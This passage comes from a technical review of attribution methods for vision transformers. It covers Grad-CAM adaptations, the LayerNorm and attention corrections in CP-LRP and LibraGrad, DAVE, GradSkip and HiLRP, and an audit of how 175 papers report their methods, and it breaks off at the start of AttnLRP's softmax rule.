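The derivative with respect to $F_{i,k}$ is $w^c_k/49$ for every patch, so Grad-CAM gives feature $k$ the same weight. Before the ReLU, the 49 cells of the map add up to $y^c - b_c$, the class score without the bias. The original class activation mapping, Grad-CAM's predecessor, uses this same setup. Eshghi and colleagues describe it as taking its weights directly from a classifier that follows global average pooling.

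The tutorial and MMPretrain both use this final LayerNorm for Swin. The library's documentation instead lists the first LayerNorm of the last block, where the result does not hold because attention and an MLP still follow. At the final LayerNorm, the map divides the score exactly among the final tokens, but not among regions of the photograph, because the tokens have already exchanged information.

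Other models need different adjustments. DeiT has a distillation token as well as [CLS], so both must be removed before the patch tokens can be arranged in a grid. SegFormer accepts images of different sizes, so the grid's dimensions must be set from the size of each image. SigLIP, which matches images with texts, uses a learned query to combine the final patch tokens in an extra attention layer. Its patch tokens therefore also have gradients at the last layer, but unlike Swin's, these gradients are not equal across patches.

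### Attention weights as feature maps

Chefer and colleagues got the blank map in 2020 and used attention instead. They treated the last attention layer's [CLS] token as the feature map, which they called "the best way we found". Wall and colleagues interpret this as using the attention weights from [CLS] to the patches, but note that the description does not specify which table to use or how to combine the heads. They also consider the method a practical fix without a formal derivation.

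On that reading, each head supplies one 14 × 14 map, so there are 12 channels instead of 768. Let $A_{h,i}$ be the weight that [CLS] gives to patch $i$ in head $h$. One can follow the original formula and average the gradients over the patches to get one weight per head. Many methods skip the averaging and multiply each attention weight by its own gradient:

$$L_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_h \bar g_h A_{h,i}\Big) \qquad\text{or}\qquad L_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \max\!\Big(0, \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{h,i}}\Big) A_{h,i}$$

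Here $\bar g_h$ is the average gradient for head $h$, and $H$ is the number of heads. Suppose a single head gives two patches attention weights of 0.6 and 0.2, with gradients of 0.5 and −0.3. The average gradient is 0.1, so the first formula gives the patches 0.06 and 0.02, while the second gives 0.30 and 0. The second patch therefore appears as weaker evidence for the class in the first map and as no evidence in the second.

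The second formula departs further from Grad-CAM but is better justified in a transformer. The head's output for [CLS] is $\sum_i A_{h,i} v_{h,i}$, where $v_{h,i}$ is the value vector of patch $i$. The gradient with respect to $A_{h,i}$ is therefore the dot product of $v_{h,i}$ with the gradient of the score at the head's output. If a patch's value vector is close to zero, its gradient is too, however much attention the patch receives. This corrects a fault of attention rollout, which uses attention without considering the value vectors. Averaging the gradients reintroduces the fault because every patch in a head then gets the same weight.

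Chefer and colleagues also used the second formula, the product of gradient and attention, in their 2021 method for models with several kinds of input. They multiplied the resulting matrices across layers, whereas the Grad-CAM variants use a single layer. Nearly the same calculation can therefore be called Grad-CAM in one paper and be part of a competing method in another.

### From words to image patches

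Models that combine images and text also have a cross-attention table, in which each word has a row of weights over the image patches. A researcher can therefore make separate heatmaps for "dog" and "bed". The tables after cross-attention have one row per word and cannot form a picture. Wall and colleagues conclude that only the attention weights and the normalised image tokens entering the layer are suitable.

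*Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju et al., 2021) introduced the most influential example, ALBEF, a model trained on pairs of images and captions. Ramprasaath Selvaraju had also led the original work on Grad-CAM. ALBEF encodes the image and the text separately, then combines them in a multimodal encoder where words attend to image patches.

Li and colleagues tested two versions of Grad-CAM on this model. One uses the attention from [CLS] to the patches in the last layer of the image encoder, takes gradients from the image-text similarity score, and averages over heads. The other uses cross-attention in the third layer of the multimodal encoder, takes gradients from the image-text matching score, and averages over heads and words.

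The task was to find the object that a phrase describes, without training on any boxes. The researchers used the heatmap to rank boxes that an existing detector had proposed, then counted how often the top box was right.

| | Validation | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 34.29% | 36.91% | 33.56% |
| Grad-CAM on the image encoder | 51.58% | 60.09% | 40.19% |
| Grad-CAM on cross-attention | 58.46% | 65.89% | 46.25% |

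Both versions did much better than earlier methods, but the earlier methods used weaker text representations, and ALBEF had seen the test images during pretraining. The cross-attention version scored about six percentage points higher than the other on all three sets. The two versions also use different scores and different parts of the model, so the table does not show which change produced the gain.

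Li and colleagues compared the cross-attention layers on the validation set and used the third, which located objects best. The advantage held on the two test sets, which are a fairer measure because they weren't used to choose the layer. They also compared heatmaps from a question-answering version of ALBEF with maps of where people looked to answer the same questions. The rank correlation over 1,374 question-image pairs was 0.205, which is positive but weak, although they call it high.

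The blank-map problem can also occur on the text side. Wall and colleagues used BLIP, a related model, to make a heatmap for each word of "A dog on a white bed". The maps differed by word and layer, and in later layers became diffuse or vanished for ordinary words. The matching score comes from the text's own [CLS] token, so changes to the other words' representations in late layers have little or no effect on it. One remedy is to take the head weights from that [CLS] token and apply them to the chosen word's attention. As with image patches, the resulting map can look informative even when the word no longer affects the score.

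### What 175 papers reported

Wall and colleagues also examined how researchers describe their use of Grad-CAM on transformers. On April 17, 2026, they searched Google Scholar for papers from 2021 onward that mention both. They kept the roughly 550 papers available from the open-access site for major computer vision conferences, the proceedings of the machine learning conference NeurIPS, or the journal *IEEE Access*. They checked which of these applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a vision transformer, then read and coded 175 papers, including some from other sources that had introduced an adaptation.

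| Source or justification given for the method | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only methods made for convolutional networks | 101 |
| A justification, or earlier work on transformers that the researchers followed | 26 |
| Earlier work on transformers, with no statement that the researchers used its method | 18 |
| Only the pytorch-grad-cam code | 17 |
| No source for Grad-CAM at all | 13 |

Of the 26 papers in the second row, 13 introduced or adequately described a distinct adaptation, and 13 followed an existing one. Of the latter, eight used ALBEF's method, three used that of Chefer and colleagues, and the remaining two each used a different method.

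Even the 13 distinct adaptations left gaps. *Squeeze-and-Excitation Vision Transformer for Lung Nodule Classification* (2025) computes one weight per token instead of one per feature. According to Wall and colleagues, its formula then adds up the weighted tokens:

$$w_x = \frac{1}{d}\sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^x_i}, \qquad \mathrm{Map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_x w_x A^x\Big)$$

Here $A^x$ is the vector of token $x$, with $d$ features. Because the sum runs over the tokens, the result has one number per feature and none per patch. The formula as written cannot produce a heatmap, so the software must have done something the formula omits.

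The audit covers only part of the literature. Its keyword search misses papers that use other terms, its choice of sources excludes many journals and conferences, and its count for 2026 stops in April. The researchers defined both Grad-CAM and vision transformers broadly, so the corpus includes relatives such as Score-CAM, which uses no gradients, and models such as Swin, for which adapting Grad-CAM is less problematic. They also had to infer some procedures from incomplete descriptions. Another sample might give different percentages, but it would have to be very different for most papers in it to describe their procedures fully.

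The audit measured reporting, not the quality of the heatmaps. A paper that cites only the original method may have used a sensible layer, and may come with code that shows which one. The 17 papers that cite only the library are not necessarily the worst documented, because citing the library narrows down the procedure more than citing the 2016 paper does. Even so, the library's materials suggest different layers for the same kind of model.

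### A useful port that needs its settings

Grad-CAM on a vision transformer takes a few lines of code and one backward pass, and it can produce a different map for each class. In Bousselham and colleagues' speed test on ViT-B/16, it processed 108 images per second, against 21 for Chefer and colleagues' 2021 method and 4 for LRP. ALBEF's results also show that it can locate objects well, and for that purpose accurate boxes are enough to justify using it, whether or not its theory is sound.

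But good results on one model don't guarantee good results on another. Bousselham and colleagues ran the token-feature version on four sizes of OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and measured accuracy on ImageNet as they removed parts of each image. The table gives the area under the accuracy curve, in percent, for maps of the class each model predicted.

| Model | Highest scores removed first (lower is better) | Lowest scores removed first (higher is better) |
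|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 36.52 | 32.01 |
| ViT-L/14 | 23.81 | 45.24 |
| ViT-H/14 | 40.98 | 45.26 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 57.53 | 40.06 |

On ViT-L/14, the Grad-CAM map separated important regions from unimportant ones. On ViT-bigG/14, removing the regions that Grad-CAM ranked highest harmed the model's performance less than removing those it ranked lowest, the reverse of what a correct ranking would produce. ViT-B/16 had the same problem to a lesser degree. When the maps were computed for the correct class instead of the predicted one, ViT-B/16's two removal scores improved to 22.86 and 45.26, a far larger change than at any other model size.

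Grad-CAM baselines are hard to compare across papers because the name covers different procedures. In Chefer and colleagues' test against object outlines, Grad-CAM used attention weights from the last layer and did worse than both raw attention and attention rollout. In Bousselham and colleagues' version of the test, it used token features and did better than both, with an mIoU of 44.50 against 43.83 and 40.64. The two groups also tested different models, so it is unclear how much of the reversal comes from the different versions of Grad-CAM. A claim that a new method beats Grad-CAM applies only to the version tested.

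The freedom to choose settings is most harmful when the heatmap is used as evidence about the model. Suppose someone tries all 12 blocks on a medical classifier and publishes the map that best covers the tumour. That map no longer shows that the classifier relies on the tumour, because it was chosen for covering the tumour. The person may not intend to mislead, since a map that looks right also seems to come from correctly configured software. Fixing the settings in advance, or choosing them on separate images with a perturbation test, would avoid this problem.

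Convolutional networks allow some of this freedom too, since users can run Grad-CAM on an earlier layer, but they have a standard layer with a reason behind it. Eshghi and colleagues call the move from feature maps to tokens "not cosmetic". In the audit, 135 of the 175 papers used Grad-CAM only for illustration, where a poor choice mostly affects how readers understand a figure. Another 23 used it inside a larger system, for example to select patches or propose outlines, where the choice can also change the system's output.

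### What a full description includes

Wall and colleagues ask researchers to state which table and layer they used, which score they differentiated, how they combined gradients, heads and tokens, and how they turned the result into a picture. They do not recommend one correct version. These details can fit in a caption, which for the port at the start of this section could read: "ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels, output of the first LayerNorm in block 12; gradients of the tiger-cat score before the softmax, averaged over the 196 patches without [CLS]; weighted sum over 768 features, then ReLU; 14 × 14 grid in row order, enlarged bilinearly and scaled from 0 to 1."

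A description of an attention version also has to specify which token's attention the map shows, whether the gradients are averaged or multiplied entry by entry with the attention weights, and whether the ReLU comes before or after the heads are combined. For cross-attention, it should also name the words used to produce the map and the score that links the text to the image. Someone who uses an earlier adaptation can cite it instead, but has to add any details it left out, such as how to combine the heads in Chefer and colleagues' baseline.

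## Why plain gradients mislead in a transformer, and the 2022 correction

Gradient saliency avoids most of the choices that make Grad-CAM ambiguous on a transformer, because its formula applies unchanged and needs no grid of feature maps. But a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input, not how much that input contributed to the output. The usual remedy is to multiply the gradient by the input, which works well in a ReLU network but not in a transformer.

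In *XAI for Transformers* (ICML 2022), Ameen Ali and colleagues showed that LayerNorm and attention both distort Gradient × Input. They corrected both distortions by changing a few lines of code.

### Gradient × Input as a relevance rule

Ali and colleagues begin by treating Gradient × Input as a form of LRP. For any layer with inputs $x_i$ and outputs $y_j$, let $f$ be the score to explain and $R$ the Gradient × Input score of each value. By the chain rule, input $x_i$ receives the fraction $\frac{x_i}{y_j}\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$ of each output's relevance $R(y_j)$, which is the general formula that Chefer and colleagues started from in 2020. Gradient × Input therefore passes relevance down through the network without an explicit propagation rule, and one can test each layer for conservation by comparing the total relevance above and below it. The totals match in a linear layer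 without a bias.

### LayerNorm makes the relevance disappear

When LayerNorm divides by the standard deviation, it first adds a tiny constant $\epsilon$ to the variance to prevent division by zero. Leaving aside the learned scale and shift, Ali and colleagues prove that Gradient × Input gives

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_i R(y_i)$$

With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 0.00001$, only about one part in 100,000 of the relevance gets through.

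A token with two features, $x = (3, 1)$, has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so layer normalization outputs $y = (1, -1)$. Suppose the score to explain is the first output, 1. If the 3 rises to 3.1, the mean becomes 2.05 and the standard deviation 1.05, and the first output is still 1. The gradient is almost 0, and so is Gradient × Input for both features. Yet the first output is 1 because 3 is larger than 1. Holding the standard deviation at 1 makes the first output $x_1 - \frac{x_1 + x_2}{2} = 0.5\,x_1 - 0.5\,x_2$. The Gradient × Input scores are then 1.5 and −0.5, which sum to the output of 1.

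When a token vector has more features, individual scores can be far from zero, but they still cancel. For $x = (3, 2, 1)$, the first output is 1.22, and Gradient × Input gives the three features scores of 0.61, −0.82 and 0.20, which sum to 0. The middle feature has the largest absolute score. Holding the standard deviation constant gives scores of 2.45, −0.82 and −0.41, which sum to 1.22, and the first feature now has the largest absolute score. The distortion can therefore change the ranking as well as the total.

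LayerNorm causes this by removing scale. Multiplying every feature of a token by 10 leaves the output almost unchanged, so a small step in that direction also has almost no effect. The sum of Gradient × Input over the token's features measures that effect, so it is close to zero.

Residual connections only partly protect relevance from the effects of LayerNorm. In ViT-B/16, they carry relevance around the LayerNorms inside each block, but nothing bypasses the final LayerNorm between the last block and the classifier. In BERT, which normalises after each residual connection, all the relevance has to pass through every LayerNorm.

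### Attention adds relevance or reverses it

An attention head has a different effect. Ali and colleagues write its output for token $j$ as $y_j = \sum_i x_i\,p_{ij}$, where $p_{ij}$ is the weight that token $j$ gives to token $i$. They treat the value matrix as a separate linear layer. The weights come from scores $q_{ij}$, which depend on the tokens $x_i$ that supply the keys and on the tokens $x'_j$ that supply the queries. Gradient × Input then gives

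$$\sum_i R(x_i) + \sum_j R(x'_j) = \sum_j R(y_j) + 2\sum_j \mathrm{Cov}_j(q_{:j},\,x)^\top\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}$$

The covariance, taken under the attention weights of token $j$, measures whether tokens with high scores also have high values. It is rarely zero because the scores come from the same tokens. The proposition assumes that scores and tokens average zero, but the same equation follows without this assumption.

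Suppose one token attends to two others, each represented by a single number, 5 and 0. The attention scores are 0.4 times these numbers, or 2 and 0. The weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 4.40. Gradient × Input assigns 5.45 to the first token, 0 to the second and 1.05 to the token that supplied the query. These add up to 6.50, which exceeds the output by 2.10, twice the covariance between scores and values under the attention weights. The excess arises because the values alone account for the whole output, but the gradient also includes the effects of the keys and queries.

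If the scores had the opposite sign, the first token would get a weight of only 0.12 and the output would be 0.60. Gradient × Input would add up to −1.50, so the head's total relevance would count as evidence against the output even though the head raised it. Ali and colleagues conclude that some heads may have too much or too little influence on the explanation.

### Detaching the weights and the scale

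Their correction is to treat the attention weights and LayerNorm's scaling factor as constants when computing the explanation. An attention head then becomes a linear layer whose weights happen to be $p_{ij}$, and the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 0$ applies:

$$R(x_i) = \sum_j \frac{x_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\,p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j)$$

With this approach, when an attention weight of 0.88 multiplies a value of 5, the value receives all of the resulting 4.4. In LayerNorm, only the subtraction of the mean remains, which is also linear. Earlier work had used and justified the same approach for LSTMs, recurrent networks that multiply their contents by computed gates. The method is now usually called CP-LRP, for conservative propagation.

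Nobody has to program these rules. In PyTorch, the function `detach()` leaves a number as it is but makes the backward pass treat it as a constant. It is enough to add it in two places and then run ordinary Gradient × Input:

```python
# attention
weights = scores.softmax(dim=-1).detach()
out = weights @ values

# LayerNorm, before its learned scale and shift
var = x.var(dim=-1, unbiased=False, keepdim=True)
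out = (x - x.mean(dim=-1, keepdim=True)) / (var + eps).sqrt().detach()
```

The correction doesn't change the model's predictions, and it reduces the computation in the backward pass. On sentences from SST-2, a set of film reviews, an explanation took 0.012 seconds, compared with 0.017 for unmodified Gradient × Input and 0.024 for the prediction itself.

The drawback is that CP-LRP assigns no relevance to queries and keys. In "the key to the cabinets", suppose a word's only role is to make [CLS] attend to "key". CP-LRP gives the word no credit for this, although the prediction may depend on it. The word can still receive relevance through its own value and through the residual connection. CP-LRP therefore explains how the model used the information it gathered, but not why it attended where it did. AttnLRP was introduced in 2024 to address this omission.

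### Tests on sentences, molecules and digits

Ali and colleagues first checked conservation by comparing each model's output with the sum of its scores. The CP-LRP sums were much closer to the output than the Gradient × Input sums, and the small remaining differences probably come from biases in the linear layers. On images of handwritten digits, the Gradient × Input sums were almost anticorrelated with the output.

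They then ran an insertion test. For text, they started with a sentence containing only placeholders and restored the words from highest score to lowest. They plotted the probability of the correct class as words were restored and measured the area under the curve. The table shows three of the nine datasets. BACE contains 1,522 molecules, labelled by whether they bind to a particular enzyme, and MNIST contains digits cut into irregular patches. For these two, the researchers used a transformer for graphs and restored nodes instead of words.

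| Method (higher is better) | SST-2 | BACE | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.624 | 0.324 |
| Attention rollout | 0.713 | 0.653 | 0.358 |
| Gradient-weighted attention (Chefer and colleagues, 2021) | 0.821 | 0.675 | 0.426 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.847 | 0.646 | 0.942 |
| Attention rule alone | 0.855 | 0.645 | 0.942 |
| LayerNorm rule alone | 0.907 | 0.702 | 0.947 |
| Both rules (CP-LRP) | 0.908 | 0.707 | 0.948 |

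On SST-2, the LayerNorm rule alone accounts for 0.060 of the 0.061 improvement over Gradient × Input. Uncorrected gradients still beat both attention methods, so on this task the distortion did less harm than leaving out the values and the MLPs, as those methods do.

On the molecule datasets, by contrast, uncorrected Gradient × Input does worse than rollout and gradient-weighted attention, and the attention rule alone does not help. Another test removes the lowest-scoring nodes first and measures how much the output changes, where a smaller change is better. On BACE, CP-LRP scored 1.61 and a random order scored 1.95. Uncorrected Gradient × Input did worse than random, at 2.06, so it can fail to identify even the nodes that do not matter.

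The attention rule helps less consistently than the LayerNorm rule. On IMDB's longer film reviews, using it alone lowered the insertion score from 0.920 to 0.911. But in the SST-2 test that removes the lowest-scoring words, adding it to the LayerNorm rule improved the result from 1.78 to 1.56.

On the digits, Gradient × Input scored 0.942, almost as high as CP-LRP, even though its totals were badly wrong. An insertion test uses only the order of the scores, and a method can rank inputs well without satisfying conservation.

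Totals and signs matter more when comparing contributions across texts. Ali and colleagues used CP-LRP to measure the relevance of people's names in a public DistilBERT sentiment classifier, and found no consistent difference between male and female names. The names "lee", "barry" and "coen" were among those that pushed the classifier most towards "positive", while "chan", "castro" and "saddam hussein" pushed it most towards "negative". A map showing only positive relevance would have missed the second group.

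### LibraGrad: products double and quotients cancel

CP-LRP covers two operations. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, looked for a general principle that would also cover others. They start from a condition that explains why gradients worked so well on convolutional networks:

$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_k b_k\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_k}$$

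Here the $b_k$ are the network's biases. The equation requires the Gradient × Input scores of all inputs and biases to add up to the output. Any function that is linear near the input satisfies it, so ReLU networks do almost everywhere. Stacking or adding such functions preserves the condition, so residual connections do not violate it.

Multiplication and division do not conserve total relevance. Multiplication doubles it, as Chefer and colleagues had proved for matrix products. If the network multiplies 2 by 3, the output is 6, but each factor gets 6, for a total of 12. Division reduces the total to zero. If the network divides 6 by 3, the output is 2, but the numerator gets 2 and the denominator gets −2. The same framework therefore covers both the doubling in matrix products and the collapse in LayerNorm.

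Mehri and colleagues adjust the backward pass wherever such an operation occurs. Their fixes for attention and LayerNorm are the same as in CP-LRP. For GELU, $z\,\Phi(z)$, they treat $\Phi(z)$ as a constant. This makes the slope equal the ratio of output to input, which restores the match between Gradient × Input and the epsilon rule. Some newer transformers use SwiGLU, which multiplies the outputs of two parallel branches. For SwiGLU, the correction halves the gradient of each branch, so in the example of 2 times 3, each factor gets 3. Attention weights do not get this equal split because the softmax branch itself violates the condition.

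The correction works with any method that uses gradients. The table shows averages over seven vision transformers. The deletion score measures how far accuracy falls, and the outline score measures agreement with the object's shape. Higher is better for both. FullGrad+ adds up the Gradient × Input scores at every layer and for every bias.

| Method | Deletion, plain | Deletion, corrected | Outlines, plain | Outlines, corrected |
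|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 30.7 | 45.1 | 39.9 | 54.8 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 48.7 | 51.5 | 56.4 | 64.0 |
| FullGrad+ | 40.6 | 64.2 | 43.4 | 67.9 |

Random scores give 25.4 and 38.3, so plain Gradient × Input was barely better than chance at finding objects. Integrated Gradients, at 32.1 on deletion, did not help much either, despite needing 50 steps per image. In theory its scores add up to the change in output, but Mehri and colleagues found large errors in practice and proved that a fixed number of steps cannot avoid them.

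The correction improved gradient-weighted attention the least, probably because that method uses the gradient only to weight attention maps. The general-purpose FullGrad+ then overtook it on both averages. The correction also helped on MLP-Mixer, an image model without attention, which suggests attention is not the main source of the problem.

An ablation on EVA2-S, a vision transformer with SwiGLU, supports this. Corrected FullGrad+ had a deletion score of 71.7. The score fell to 65.2 without the attention fix and to 49.9 without the LayerNorm fix, close to the uncorrected method's 48.0. The GELU-type fix made almost no difference. Leaving out both the attention and LayerNorm fixes gave 61.2, much better than leaving out the LayerNorm fix alone. The corrections evidently interact, and adding one can lower the score when another is missing. On the outlines, however, the attention and LayerNorm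 fixes were about equally important.

The correction did not improve every score in the paper's tables, although the paper describes the improvement as universal. On X-ray images, the correction lowered the deletion score of Gradient × Input from 25.5 to 21.6. On one large model, the outline score of a Grad-CAM variant fell from 60.3 to 46.7.

CP-LRP also did worse than expected, averaging 39.8 on deletion and 45.5 on the outlines. On ViT-L, which has no SwiGLU, it should differ from corrected Gradient × Input only in how it treats GELU, yet the two scored 33.2 and 40.5 on deletion. Either GELU matters more in ViT-L than in EVA2-S, or the two implementations differ in some other way.

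Researchers have since used corrected gradients for other purposes. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses them to find circuits, small sets of connected internal features that account for a prediction. The test of a circuit is whether keeping only its features preserves the class score. With ordinary gradients, the circuits scored 74.2% on this test for a standard vision transformer, 64.1% for DINOv2 and 52.2% for CLIP. With a LibraGrad-style correction, they scored 94.1%, 85.1% and 82.3%. This evidence is useful because it does not depend on where a heatmap falls in the picture. For language models, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses a modified backward pass to trace failures on realistic benchmarks. It uses Gradient × Input to measure how much relevance one token passes to another.

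### Noise in the gradients of vision transformers

A vision transformer's pixel-level maps can still be hard to read after the totals are restored. They often show the grid of patches, and small changes to the photograph can alter them considerably.

The grid comes from the first step of the model. If $p$ is the list of pixel values in a patch, the model computes the token $t = Ep$ plus a positional encoding, with the same matrix $E$ for every patch. The gradient for the pixels is therefore

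$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial p} = E^\top\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial t}$$

Every patch's gradient is a mixture of the same learned patterns, the rows of $E$, but the mixtures need not match where two patches meet. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports that ViT-B/16 maps relating a test image to a training image consistently show this patch structure, and attributes it to the patch-embedding step.

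Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, address both the grid and the instability. They write each layer as $F(X) = L(X)\,X + B$, where $L(X)$ is a linear operation that depends on the input. In attention, for example, $L(X)$ mixes the tokens according to the attention weights. The product rule splits the derivative into two parts:

$$D_X F = L(X) + \big(D_X L(X)(\cdot)\big)X$$

The term $L(X)$ is the operation the layer applied to its input. The other term describes how that operation would change if the input changed, and it can be large even when the operation is stable. For example, a ripple of $0.01\sin(1000x)$ in an attention weight never changes the weight by more than 0.01, but its slope reaches 10. A gradient map would mostly show the ripple.

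In DAVE, Wróbel and colleagues drop this term by detaching the operations from the input, which has the same effect as LibraGrad's corrections for attention, LayerNorm and GELU. They drop it because it is unstable, whereas Ali and colleagues wanted to conserve relevance.

To suppress the grid, DAVE then rotates the photograph slightly, computes a map and rotates the map back. After this, the cat's ear is in its original place but the grid lies at an angle. Averaging over many rotations of up to 20 degrees keeps the ear and blurs the grid. The method also adds random noise to each copy, as SmoothGrad does, and finally multiplies the averaged map by the input:

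$$\mathrm{DAVE}(X) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau,\varepsilon}\big[\tau^{-1}\big(W_L(\tau(X + \varepsilon))\big)\big] \odot X$$

Here $\tau$ is a rotation, $\varepsilon$ is the noise and $W_L$ is the combined operation of all the layers. The experiments use 50 samples per image.

The researchers tested the maps against boxes around objects in ImageNet pictures. "Peak" is the percentage of maps whose highest point falls on the object, and "share" is the percentage of the total attribution inside the box. DeiT III is a vision transformer trained with an improved recipe.

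| Method | ViT-B/16, peak | ViT-B/16, share | DeiT III-B/16, peak | DeiT III-B/16, share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | 32.67 | 55.33 | 30.01 | 67.32 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.27 | 56.02 | 31.48 | 68.10 |
| Chefer and colleagues (CVPR method) | 54.98 | 80.82 | 52.27 | 81.94 |
| AttnLRP | 58.40 | 60.75 | 53.84 | 77.65 |
| DAVE | 60.19 | 78.60 | 65.76 | 82.43 |

SmoothGrad improved on Gradient × Input by less than two percentage points in every column, so averaging ordinary gradients over noisy copies is not enough. DAVE did best in three columns and did worse than Chefer and colleagues' method in the fourth. The table does not show how much of DAVE's advantage comes from detaching and how much from the rotations.

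DAVE also kept the class probability steadiest when the researchers removed the lowest-scoring pixels first. In an illustrated example, its map stayed consistent after a small rotation and shift of the photograph, while the AttnLRP and LeGrad maps did not. DAVE averages over rotations by design, so this consistency is less impressive than it seems. Its maps are also cleaner because it removes the grid-like components, which Wróbel and colleagues acknowledge contribute to the model's behaviour. They do this because the components vary little between images and so help little in explaining any one prediction. The final map therefore omits part of what the model did, and it takes 50 passes to compute.

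### Rescaling gradients instead of detaching them

GradSkip, described in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026), keeps the distorted gradients but tries to compensate by rescaling each layer's gradient to the same overall size. This prevents a layer from dominating just because its gradients are large, but it cannot correct errors within a layer, such as the wrong ranking in the LayerNorm example.

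Next, GradSkip weights the attention heads. Half of a head's weight depends on how much it attends to tokens with large gradients, and heads below a quarter of the maximum in their layer get nothing for this half. The other half depends on the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is high when a head concentrates on a few tokens. The method then passes relevance $R^l$ from block $l$ to the one below:

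$$R^{l-1} = \beta^l\,(\tilde W^l)^\top R^l + (1-\beta^l)\,R^l$$

The matrix $\tilde W^l$ combines the weighted heads with the sizes of the gradients and token vectors, and $\beta^l$ is the share that goes through attention. The rest goes straight down the residual connection. Unlike rollout, which fixes this share at one half, GradSkip computes it from the image:

$$\beta^l = \frac{\sum|\tilde\nabla O^l \cdot O^l|}{\sum|\tilde\nabla O^l \cdot O^l| + \sum|\tilde\nabla O^l \cdot O^{l-1}|}$$

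where $O^l$ is the output of block $l$ and $\tilde\nabla O^l$ its rescaled gradient. Buratti and colleagues state that a block which leaves its tokens unchanged will therefore contribute very little. The formula does not have this effect. If $O^l$ equals $O^{l-1}$, the two sums are the same and $\beta^l$ is one half, exactly as in rollout. The block output already includes the residual connection, so comparing it with the block's input does not isolate what attention added.

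GradSkip's starting point is also unclear. It discards [CLS] and begins with the gradients of the patch tokens in the last layer. If these are taken at the output of the last block, in a model that classifies from [CLS] alone, they are all zero, as they are for Grad-CAM. The software presumably takes the gradients from somewhere else.

GradSkip nevertheless did well in its tests. On 5,000 ImageNet pictures with ViT-Base, it scored 0.45 on a combined insertion and deletion test, compared with 0.43 for MUTEX, a method that masks parts of the image, and 0.26 for CP-LRP. The brightest point on its map fell on the object in 86.8% of pictures, compared with 86.1% for MUTEX and 58.2% for CP-LRP. It needed about 69 billion operations per map, roughly as many as CP-LRP and a fourteenth as many as MUTEX.

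These results depend on the settings. Without the threshold that removes weak heads, the combined score fell from 0.45 to 0.37, and with only the Gini half of the weights it fell to 0.33, both well below MUTEX's score. Buratti and colleagues chose the settings on the ImageNet validation set, which was also the source of the 5,000 test pictures. They tuned the competing methods too, but the narrow lead over MUTEX could still come partly from the choice of settings.

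GradSkip conserves relevance only because it rescales the total after each block. It also uses absolute values from the start, so a patch that lowers the class score can receive as much relevance as one that raises it.

### When the relevance vanishes but the map looks right

Newer vision transformers add operations that the 2022 correction did not address. Swin merges neighbouring patches between stages, and EfficientViT replaces the softmax with a linear form of attention that has its own normalisation. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) applied existing LRP rules to such models and used ordinary gradients wherever a rule was missing. In five models, the relevance either fell to exactly zero deep in the network or grew to several times its original size.

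The failure to conserve relevance was not visible in the heatmaps. A map whose scores sum to zero still has a highest point, which can fall on the correct object. Nishankar and colleagues could not distinguish these maps from relevance-conserving ones with the usual localisation tests.

HiLRP reduces the new architectures to four types of operation, each with one rule: linear maps, products of two computed quantities, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements of tokens. Merging four patches, for example, needs no rule of its own because it joins their vectors end to end and applies a linear map. For attention, HiLRP uses the rule from CP-LRP and adds a safeguard to stop normalisation from wiping out the relevance. A model that mixes tokens in a different way would need a fifth rule.

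On EfficientViT, the highest point of the HiLRP map fell on the object in 97% of cases, compared with 55% for competing methods. But Nishankar and colleagues also show that such a figure can prove little, because in datasets of large, centred objects, a fixed bright spot in the middle of the picture gets a nearly perfect score whatever the image shows.

Holding the attention weights constant is a separate choice from correcting LayerNorm, and the evidence for it in images is mixed. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), which treats attribution as a game between two players moving backward through the network, also holds the weights constant. Letting the full gradient through the attention block reduced its localisation score on ViT-B/16 from 0.711 to 0.624. But that comparison replaces a relevance rule with an ordinary gradient, so it does not rule out a better way of propagating relevance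 through the softmax.

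## Sending relevance through the softmax: AttnLRP, 2024

CP-LRP holds the attention weights constant, so it cannot explain why a model attended where it did. In *AttnLRP*, presented at ICML in 2024, Reduan Achtibat and colleagues tried to explain the attention weights too, without reintroducing the distortions of plain gradients. They argued that earlier researchers had applied standard LRP rules to operations the rules do not fit. Ding, Voita, Chefer and their colleagues passed relevance through the softmax in ways that could make the relevance values explode, and Ali and colleagues avoided the problem by passing no relevance through it. Achtibat and colleagues instead derived a rule for each operation from its Taylor expansion, as Montavon and colleagues had done for ReLU networks.

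### A linear approximation and its remainder

Take one output $f_j(x)$ of any layer, and let $J_{ji}$ be its derivative with respect to input $i$ at some reference point. The output then splits into a linear part and a remainder:

$$f_j(x) = \sum_i J_{ji}\,x_i + \tilde b_j$$

The remainder $\tilde b_j$ acts like a bias. It contains the function's constant part and the error of the approximation. If the output has relevance $R_j$, each input receives a share in proportion to its term in the sum:

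$$R_i = \sum_j J_{ji}\,x_i\,\frac{R_j}{f_j(x)}$$

The bias absorbs the rest of the relevance. For a linear layer, this is the epsilon rule with $\epsilon = 0$. Achtibat and colleagues treat the bias as an extra unit that keeps its relevance, so the total including that unit is conserved, but the bias's share never reaches a token.

The procedure does not specify where to put the reference point and whether to leave the remainder in the bias or share it among the inputs. AttnLRP makes these choices differently for the softmax, products and normalisation.

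### The softmax rule

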